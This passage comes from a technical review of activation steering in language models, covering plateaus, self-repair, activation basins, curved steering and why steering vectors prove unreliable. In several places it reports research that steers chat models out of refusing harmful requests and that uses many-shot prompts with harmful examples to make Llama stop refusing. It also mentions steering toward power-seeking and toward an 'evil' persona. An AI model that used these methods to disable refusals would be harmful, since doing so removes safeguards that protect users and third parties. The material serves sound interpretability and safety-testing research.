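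Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions for natural languages, programming languages, and concepts such as age, honesty and refusal. They kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular. They compared these with dictionary directions from a sparse autoencoder and with MELBO directions, which are found by searching for the directions that change later activations the most. As one control, they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

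| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Difference of randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO result is the weakest of the three, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42. The contrastive result is better supported. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. For the contrastive directions, p also stayed above 2 when they changed the layer, the threshold, the source of the texts or the measure of the response, and when they added vectors instead of rotating. Across these variations and the five other models, the mean p was between 2.24 and 2.63.

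### How much the exponent proves

To check the method, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a small artificial network whose concepts they knew exactly. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4,096 to 16,384 concepts, and it had to recover two active concepts from a noisy input. Along the true concept directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

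They argue that the values in language models are therefore probably too low, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own concepts. They may be right, but a p of 2.3 could equally come from nearly perfect directions in a model that corrects errors only weakly. The test on the artificial network doesn't establish which explanation is correct. That network's neurons use the cube of a tanh function, which almost erases small inputs by design, so the test shows that the method detects error correction where somebody has built it in.

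The exponent p also can't identify concepts by itself. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts. They also mention other possible explanations for plateaus. Training might create broad basins that draw activations in. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to steering. Or the layers might push activations back towards the curved surface on which real ones lie, without treating any fixed direction as special.

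The effect is modest, and its size matters more for steering than its cause does. If the same formula held for an even mixture of 100 equally sensitive directions, a p of 2.3 would mean that the mixture needed only about 35% more push than one direction alone. Individual directions differ much more than that, since the 70-fold range in KL divergence that the same study found would correspond to roughly an eightfold range in push under the quadratic formula. A model's weak response to random noise is probably due more to these differences in sensitivity than to special treatment of single concepts.

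### Artificial activations have weaker plateaus

If a separate threshold for each concept caused plateaus, any activation made of a few concepts at normal strengths should sit on a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests this in GPT-2 Small. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break real activations into an average of about 21 active dictionary directions each. They then replaced these directions with others at the same strengths. In the frequency-matched version, each replacement was active about as often in ordinary text as the original. The structured version also roughly copied the angles between the strongest direction and the rest.

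The first experiment moved real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the distance at which the final activation changed fastest. The second started from each kind of activation, moved it towards a random one, and measured how far it had to move before the final activation shifted by a set amount.

| Kind of activation | Distance to the jump when moving towards it | Plateau around it |
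|---|---|---|
| Real | 20.6 | Largest |
| Structured | 21.7 | Similar to random |
| Frequency-matched | 24.8 | Smallest |
| Random, with matched covariance | 26.2 | Small |

The structured activations worked nearly as well as real ones as targets, partly because they were closer to the starting points than the frequency-matched ones were. When progress was measured as a share of the distance to the target, the jump came at 52% for real targets, 56% for structured ones, 57% for frequency-matched ones and 65% for random ones.

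The structured activations did no better than random ones as starting points. Autoencoder errors don't explain this, because real activations kept their plateaus after passing through the same autoencoder. The particular combination of directions seems to matter, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, where each concept has an independent threshold.

The experiment doesn't rule that version out. The dictionary directions may not be the concepts that GPT-2 uses, and each replacement direction had the same strength as the one it replaced, which could be abnormal for the replacement. A reading of 0.5 in the two-neuron example is on the boundary. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model.

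### Self-repair after removing a component

Language models can also compensate when a researcher removes the entire output of a component, such as an attention head. Later components change their outputs in a way that partly makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens while the model computes a single token, so it differs from a recovery later in the generated text. It also differs from a plateau, which is a weak response to a changed activation, whatever caused the change.

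In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change to an earlier one. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and factual prompts, such as one about which sport a professional player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a slightly later attention layer then contributed much more to the model's top answer. Some late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair can't simply be a result of training with missing parts.

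Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from Pythia and other models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the amount a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token, minus the amount that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

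They estimate that possibly 30% of it comes from normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final activation, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and the head's direct contribution changes by ΔD, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔD

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes the final activation about 2% shorter, then S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss, without any compensation by later components. Directional ablation should have a similar side effect. In the example from the first section, it shortened an activation from 10 to 8, so the next layer receives the remaining part scaled up by 25%.

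### Layers that partly undo each other

Layers partly correct each other even in ordinary runs, without any added perturbation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. If they are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern was absent early in OLMo's training and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through.

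When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposing correction grew or shrank almost linearly. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, which resembles self-repair.

The second layer cancels some parts of the first layer's contribution and reinforces others. Patrawala and colleagues used the second layer's Jacobian to measure how it responds to each part. Many of the strongest parts had a value near −1, which means the second layer cancels them almost completely. Others had a value near 0.5, which means it reinforces them by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this directly.

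This mechanism can't be the main cause of plateaus, because GPT-2, where researchers first found them, is one of the two model families without it. Also, a layer that cancels a fixed share of every change makes the whole curve less steep but doesn't create a jump.

The next layer's correction could still make steering harder. Patrawala and colleagues found that it begins to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled. They think this may be why earlier researchers had to amplify some concepts to as much as ten times their highest natural value before steering worked. They propose steering along directions that the next layer doesn't correct, but did not test this.

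## What happens when steering moves activations away from those that text produces?

Steering almost always produces activations that no text would produce, yet the model usually still writes coherent text. One likely reason is that later layers process many of these activations much like those from text. Some steering methods move activations along a curve instead of a straight line to keep them closer to those from text. These methods work well in a toy task, but results in chat models are mixed.

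### Moving activations around a circle

Finlayson and colleagues studied how layers respond to unnatural activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They took an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it, and moved the activation around the circle

c(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x divided by its norm. The circle passes through x at 0 degrees and through −x at 180 degrees. Every point on it has the same norm, so differences in the model's response can't be due to length. They sent each point through one or more layers, written f, and measured two quantities:

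norm growth = ‖f(c(θ))‖ / ‖c(θ)‖

speed = ‖d f(c(θ)) / dθ‖

Speed is the distance the output moves per unit of rotation. The layers keep neighbouring points close together where speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. A basin appears as a stretch of low speed between two peaks. In some experiments, all context except the marker that opens a text was removed to isolate the feedforward layers, which earlier work had identified as the source of activation plateaus.

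Researchers compared activations from ordinary text with several kinds of synthetic activations. One kind was drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, and these were the hardest to tell apart from the natural ones.

### Natural and synthetic activations behave differently

Natural activations usually grew moderately in norm from layer to layer, while Gaussian ones shrank at many layers. This shrinking is unlikely to be chance. If a layer adds an update of length 10 to an activation of norm 50, the norm falls only if the cosine similarity between the two is below −0.1. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is more than six standard deviations below the average, so the layers must be systematically adding updates that point partly opposite to these activations.

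Norm growth alone separated natural from synthetic activations well at some layers. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layer reached 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. The worst layers tested, all at the beginning or end of the model, reached 0.478, 0.555 and 0.618. Natural activations therefore have some structure that their mean and covariance don't capture, and the middle layers respond to it.

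Finlayson and colleagues also injected synthetic activations at one layer and followed them through later ones. The activations' norm growth gradually approached the natural rate, which the researchers interpret as the model routing them back to natural regions. This evidence is indirect. Each layer adds its own output to the stream, so the synthetic part may simply be a shrinking share of the total.

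The barriers between activations are more convincing. As an activation moved along a circle through two natural activations, the model's output changed slowly near each of them and quickly at a barrier somewhere in between. Pairs of Gaussian activations generally shared one basin, with no such barrier. On 128 new pairs of natural activations, barrier height separated natural from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 in Qwen, 0.963 in Llama and 0.984 in OLMo. The difference appeared only over several layers, not after a single one.

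Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins. The word "attracting" is slightly too strong, because low speed means only that points spread apart less than those around them, not that they converge.

### Steering as a move between basins

On this account, steering works by pushing an activation over a barrier into another basin. Later layers undo a push that is too weak, and one that is too strong overshoots.

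Finlayson and colleagues first illustrated this with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its answer into the basin where refusals lie. The model refused, and many later activations also lay in that basin. But by then the model was continuing a refusal, so those activations would probably have been there anyway.

The effect of steering from English to Chinese was easier to measure, because a single token shows whether the output has changed script. The steering vector was the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average layer 16 activations on English and Chinese Wikipedia pages. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest.

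Their adaptive method chooses a steering strength for each token. It measures speed along the steering direction, then chooses the strength that moves the activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, up to a maximum. It doesn't steer if the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The table gives the script of the most likely next token, on 10,000 held-out Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens from other web pages. Language-neutral tokens, such as punctuation, make up the rest.

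| Steering strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

On the other web text, the adaptive method cut non-Chinese output by about a fifth, from 8.18% to 6.61%. This closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the best possible one, compared with only 9% on Wikipedia. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from ordinary tuning.

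These gains are real but small. They are consistent with the basin account but don't establish it, because any method that adjusts the strength for each token might beat a fixed strength. A useful comparison would be a method that steers every token's activation with the same relative strength or turns it to the same angle. The test also covers only one pair of languages and doesn't check whether the Chinese text makes sense.

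### No prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly

A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the activations that prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. A point shifted by a steering vector is very unlikely to land exactly on another of these points. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a precise version of this claim in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*.

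They assume that the model's neurons are smooth functions and that its starting weights come from a continuous random distribution. They also assume that the examples behind the steering vector, at least two for each side of the contrast, differ in length and in their tokens. For two prompts s and s′ and model weights Θ, let

g(Θ) = ‖x(s′, Θ) − x̃(s, Θ)‖²

Here x(s′, Θ) is the ordinary activation on prompt s′, and x̃(s, Θ) is the steered activation on prompt s. The two match exactly when g is zero. The proof has three steps:

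1. g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. This remains true with the steering vector included, because that vector is itself calculated from the model's activations.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. For example, sin w is zero only at isolated values of w.
3. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is not zero.

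When the two tokens being compared are at different positions, i and k, Mishra and colleagues set every weight to zero except two position vectors, Pᵢ and Pₖ. The model then passes these vectors straight through, and

g = ‖(1 − ζₖ)Pₖ − (1 + ζᵢ)Pᵢ‖²

where ζₖ is the share of positive examples with length k minus the share of negative examples with that length, and ζᵢ is the same for length i. If the position vectors point along different lines, g is zero only when every positive example has length k and every negative one has length i. The assumption about lengths rules that out. Prompts that match in position need other constructions, but the idea is the same.

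There are only countably many prompts, so the zero probabilities for all pairs still add up to zero. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models using earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who found that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property. They also consider a steering vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token, and find that the activations almost surely still differ at the next token.

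The proof assumes a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. It doesn't directly apply to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the experiments, which encode position inside attention, though a similar construction may well work for them.

A larger limitation is that the proof covers only exact equality. It also applies to adding a random vector a millionth as long as the activation, which would have no noticeable effect. It doesn't show how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one, or whether the model behaves differently there. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

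The result also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, an activation with 4,096 entries has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts of any length above about 3,900 tokens outnumber these values, so some of them must share an activation. A guarantee proved for exact arithmetic may therefore not hold on a real computer, although this doesn't force any steered activation to match an ordinary one.

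### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts, using instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered ten prompts with a refusal vector and ten others with an "evil" persona vector. They then applied SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time. At each position, it tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that matches.

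SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered ones it found no match even at the first token. That failure proves little because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a steered activation there has only 128,000 points it could match in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A more informative result is that the tokens with the nearest activations usually reproduced the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. By this measure, the steered activations were still closer to their own prompt than to another prompt of the same length. The model behaved normally when the researchers gave it the reconstructed prompt without steering.

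They also tried longer prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples increased. They conclude that steering and prompting work differently inside the model. That may be right, but any long addition to a prompt could shift the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Measuring the shift along the refusal direction alone would be a better test.

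### What this says about attacks through prompts

Mishra and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that if a researcher can make a model misbehave by steering it, a user could do the same with a prompt. Safety tests should report steering and prompting results separately.

The proof doesn't show that prompts are safe, though, because many different activations lead to the same output. A prompt can therefore produce the same behaviour without reproducing the steered state, as happened in the experiment with 64 examples. Steerability can suggest which behaviours to test, but only testing with prompts can establish whether a user could trigger them.

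The proof is also compatible with the idea that later layers draw perturbed activations back. An activation can return to a basin without landing on one of the isolated points that prompts reach within it. Suppose steering moves an activation 10 units from a natural one and each layer halves the distance. After ten layers the two are about 0.01 apart, and the output may be the same, but they still don't match exactly. Mishra and colleagues also measured distances at the layer where they steered, before any later layer could act. Repeating their search at later layers would show how much of the distance remains.

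### Why a straight line can leave a curved set

Activations that no prompt produces exactly are easy to find, so the distance between steered activations and natural ones matters more. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line. If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them may pass through points far from any natural activation.

Suppose a model stores the day of the week on a circle of radius 10, in two dimensions of the residual stream, and everything else in a perpendicular component of length 20. Take two points on the circle, A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10). The steering vector from A to B is (−10, 10). Adding half of this vector to A gives (5, 5), which is only 7.1 from the centre, while the point halfway along the arc is (7.1, 7.1), which is still 10 from the centre. Normalisation doesn't correct this, because it rescales both components by the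 same factor, so the circular part stays 0.35 times as long as the rest instead of 0.5 times. If later layers use the radius as a measure of certainty, the edit has changed the certainty as well as the day.

The full vector takes A exactly to B, but no fixed vector moves every point on a circle to the next one. Adding the same vector to B gives (−10, 20), which is 22.4 from the centre. Moving from B to C requires (−10, −10), which is at right angles to the first vector.

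### Steering along a curve of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a measurable case of this problem in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, although the prompt didn't describe it.

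In one experiment, the mean varied from 300 to 700 while the standard deviation stayed at 100. The average activations for the different means formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation instead produced another curve. A set of linear probes could tell the means apart with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked less well the further away the other means were. A concept can therefore be easy to read with linear probes even though no single direction describes it over its whole range.

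Adding half the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 700 and 300 moved the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500, as intended, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between kept the standard deviation close to 100. Gradually changing the steering direction according to the probes also worked, but only between about 300 and 500.

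The extra spread isn't an inevitable result of taking a straight line. For an ideal normal distribution, the log probability of a number n is −(n − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives

−(n − 500)²/(2σ²) + constant

which has the right mean and the same spread. Averaging two activations at the last layer also averages their logits, apart from the final normalisation, which should make the distribution slightly narrower if anything. The extra spread must therefore come from the ways in which the model's logits differ from those of an ideal normal distribution, perhaps for numbers far from the mean. Another model might not have this problem.

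The curved path also has an advantage in this comparison, because Sarfati and colleagues built it from labelled activations at the intermediate means, while the straight line used only the two ends. Such labels are easy to get for numbers, but nobody has an equivalent scale for most behaviours. Sarfati and colleagues caution that their results cover only numerical tasks.

### Curved steering in chat models

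*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need labels for intermediate points. The method maps each activation to new coordinates in which a curved set may become flat, steers in a straight line there, and maps the result back. The new coordinates come from kernel principal component analysis, which uses products of the activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. For example, the equation of the circle x₁² + x₂² = 100 describes a straight line if x₁² and x₂² are the coordinates.

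Writing φ for the mapping, φ⁻¹ for its approximate inverse and ẑ for the unit steering direction in the new coordinates, the steered activation is

x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αẑ) + (x − φ⁻¹(φ(x)))

The last bracketed term adds back what the mapping did not capture. The same value of α can therefore move different activations by different amounts and in different directions.

As evidence that activations lie on a curved surface, Raval and colleagues compared straight-line distances with geodesics, the shortest paths that stay on the surface. On a circle, the geodesic is 1.11 times as long as the straight line for points a quarter-turn apart, and 1.57 times for opposite points. They estimated this ratio with autoencoders for four behaviours and found many values well above 1. But they measured the straight-line distance in the autoencoders' compressed coordinates and the geodesic in units of the original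 space. Stretching the coordinates could change the ratio even if the surface were flat, so these values are weak evidence of curvature.

Linear and curved steering worked about equally well on artificial data from gently curved spheres, but linear steering failed on data from strongly curved ones. The strongly curved spheres were also smaller, and the range of steering strengths was the same for all spheres, so overshooting may explain part of the effect.

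The main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For multiple-choice behaviours, the figures are the largest increases in the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points. For writing traits, they are increases in a score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi, curved | Phi, linear | Llama, curved | Llama, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
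| Accepting correction | 93.4 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |
| Power-seeking | 14.9 | 2.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Self-awareness | 25.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 15 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| Humour | 75 | 85 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Rudeness | 100 | 61 | 26.1 | 85.7 |
| Sadness | 100 | 85 | 19.5 | 15.4 |

The curved method won seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours. On writing traits it won three, tied one and lost four, and it lost badly on rudeness in Llama. The improvement is therefore consistent, as Raval and colleagues describe it, only for the multiple-choice behaviours. Linear steering hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, perhaps only because the strengths tested were too low for that model. The scores measure only the intended effect, so they can't show whether following the curve reduces side effects.

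### Using the spread of activations to limit damage

In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce steering's unintended effects on other concepts directly. If steering changes an activation by δ, its effect on a concept with direction f is f·δ. Squaring this and averaging over all other concepts gives δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ as the average of xxᵀ over many activations x from ordinary text. This average is the covariance matrix of the activations plus a term for their mean.

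Their method, COAST, keeps the norm fixed and brings every activation to a chosen cosine similarity, γ, with the concept direction v̂. With activations scaled to length 1, it solves

minimise (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x), subject to ‖x′‖ = 1 and v̂·x′ = γ

If Σ is the same in all directions, the solution is the shortest-arc rotation used in Spherical Steering. Otherwise, COAST starts from that solution and takes small descent steps, keeping the norm and the angle to v̂ fixed.

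In three dimensions, let x = (0.8, 0.6, 0), v̂ = (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.6, and let Σ have the weights 10, 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal.

| Method | Steered activation | Distance moved | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-arc rotation | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| COAST | (0.78, 0.17, 0.60) | 0.74 | 0.38 |

COAST moves the activation further, but its estimated damage is lower because it barely changes the first entry, which has the largest weight. The change along v̂ contributes 0.36 in both cases.

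COAST puts the change into directions where ordinary activations are usually close to zero, because Σ has large weights in directions where they are large or vary a lot. This is nearly the opposite of keeping activations natural. In the example, COAST changes the second entry by 0.43, although that entry's typical size is only about 0.32. If COAST does less harm, an activation's distance from natural ones is a poor guide to damage, and the directions that later layers respond to matter more. FishBack also favors directions that affect later layers less over keeping activations natural, but it measures how strongly the output responds to each direction, which Σ only approximates.

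Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters away from refusing harmful requests. They measured how often this succeeded and the models' accuracy on six small benchmarks. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simple addition. COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than Angular Steering's, and it slowed generation by 0.9–4% relative to the unsteered model.

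Its advantage over shortest-arc rotation was much smaller. These are averages over all the steering strengths they tested.

| Model | Success: rotation | Success: COAST | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |
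| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |

Most of the improvement over simple addition therefore seems to come from rotating each activation to a chosen angle, and little from Σ. Nguyen and colleagues say COAST did slightly worse in some cases because its steps were too large.

They also report that estimated damage predicts accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen. But the data points come from the same methods at different strengths. Stronger steering increases the estimate and lowers accuracy, so plain distance might predict accuracy equally well.

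## Can geometry predict whether a steering vector will work?

Geometry can partly predict whether a steering vector will work. On multiple-choice questions, steering vectors work better when the activation differences within their training pairs point in similar directions. On prompts with one-word answers, they work better when applying the model's final readout to an earlier layer already gives the right word. Neither finding necessarily applies to open-ended text, where the most detailed attempt at prediction requires running the steered model for a few tokens first.

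### Steering often backfires on individual inputs

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested averaged-difference vectors on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B. On many inputs, the vector weakened the behaviour it was supposed to strengthen. According to Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan's team traced part of the problem to the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", which persisted even when the training data were balanced. The team also found that behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. This suggests that failures depend more on the behaviour, or on the dataset that represents it, than on the model.

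In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 250 pairs at layer 13, added it with a multiplier of 1, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers on 500 new questions. The difference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset, and 50% is roughly what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

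### Agreement between training pairs

Directional agreement is how closely the activation differences of the training pairs point the same way. Braun and colleagues measured it as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Higher agreement correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In the least steerable datasets, some differences were at right angles to the vector.

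Disagreement also makes the vector shorter. Suppose that each of n differences, uᵢ, has length 1, and that two different ones have an average cosine similarity of c. Their average is m = (1/n) Σ uᵢ. Its squared length is the sum of all n² dot products between the differences, divided by n². Of these, n are dot products of a difference with itself, which equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) average c. So

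‖m‖² = (n + n(n − 1)c) / n² = c + (1 − c)/n

For large n, the length of m approaches √c. The average cosine similarity between the differences and m exactly equals ‖m‖, so for differences of equal length, directional agreement and shortening are the same measurement.

| Average cosine between pairs, c | Length of the average, many pairs | Length of the average, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
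| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Braun's thesis reports that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. By the formula, c is about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and less than about 0.06 for the least steerable. So even in the most steerable datasets, the differences from two pairs are typically about 75 degrees apart.

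The shortening complicates the main result because, with a multiplier of 1, a dataset with low agreement gets a vector half as long or less, which could by itself explain its smaller steering effect. Length is less likely to explain the other correlation, with the share of questions that move the wrong way. For small changes, shortening a vector reduces its effect on every question but doesn't turn a gain into a loss, so it shouldn't raise that share. Rescaling all 36 vectors to the same length would show how much of the difference in effect size remains.

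### Separation along the steering vector

The other predictor that Braun and colleagues tested is how well the steering vector separates the two groups of training activations, those with the answer that matches the behaviour (positive) and those with the other answer (negative). They projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculated the discriminability index

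d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups along this line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations.

Suppose the positive and negative averages are 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both are 2, d′ is 1, and a random negative example has a higher value than a random positive one about a quarter of the time. Adding the steering vector moves every activation by 2, which takes the negative average to the positive one. If the groups are normally distributed and the boundary is at 0, this raises the share of negative examples on the positive side from 2% to 98% when the standard deviations are 0.5, but only from 31% to 69% when they are 2.

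A higher d′ was associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. It was also associated with higher directional agreement, so the two predictors are not independent evidence.

Overlap between the groups can explain why steering fails to change some answers, but not why it pushes others the wrong way. A fixed vector moves every activation the same distance in the same direction along this line. If some answers still move the wrong way, the later layers must respond differently to the same shift on different inputs, which neither predictor measures.

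Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier to find directions that separate the groups better than the difference in averages does. Along these directions, the groups hardly overlapped, even in the less steerable datasets. But Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Only a test on new activations could show whether the model represents every behaviour clearly along some direction that the steering vector misses.

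### A poor estimate or no common direction?

A steering vector can fail because it averages too few pairs, which more data would fix. The pairs may also consistently capture something other than the behaviour, such as the answer letter. Or the model may have no single direction for the behaviour, and then no fixed vector will work well, however much data is used.

The formula for the average's length gives a rough test for too few pairs. With unlimited pairs, the average has length √c. With n pairs, it also contains noise with a squared length of about (1 − c)/n, nearly at right angles to the true average. The cosine similarity between the estimated vector and the true one is therefore about

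√(c / (c + (1 − c)/n))

| Number of pairs | c = 0.25 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

This agrees fairly well with the measurements in the thesis, which compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. Most datasets reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer pairs. Sampling noise is therefore too small with 250 pairs to explain why a third of the questions moved the wrong way.

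To check whether the pairs captured the wrong thing, Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats. Some formats added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the final answer letter. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others. With every format, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29% to 43% of the questions, and mostly the same datasets were hard to steer.

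Braun concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix it. The evidence supports this, but all seven formats used the same underlying questions, and all the tests used one multiple-choice format. Steering would also do badly in every format if a dataset's questions measured the behaviour poorly. Results were also much less consistent across formats for individual questions than for datasets, and for some pairs of formats the correlation across questions was negative. How often steering fails seems to depend on the dataset, while which questions it fails on depends a good deal on the vector.

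In the format experiment, when the prompts contained an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. By the formula above, that implies a c of about 0.5, twice that of the most steerable datasets in the standard format. But these vectors steered no better. Directional agreement was probably high because a dataset's positive prompts all share one instruction and its negative prompts share the opposite one, so every difference includes the effect of the same wording. Directional agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but it is a poor guide to which format to use.

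All of these results come from one 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Braun expects them to extend to other models and to other methods that add a fixed vector, but is less sure about methods that transform each activation differently.

### Can the model's readout already find the answer?

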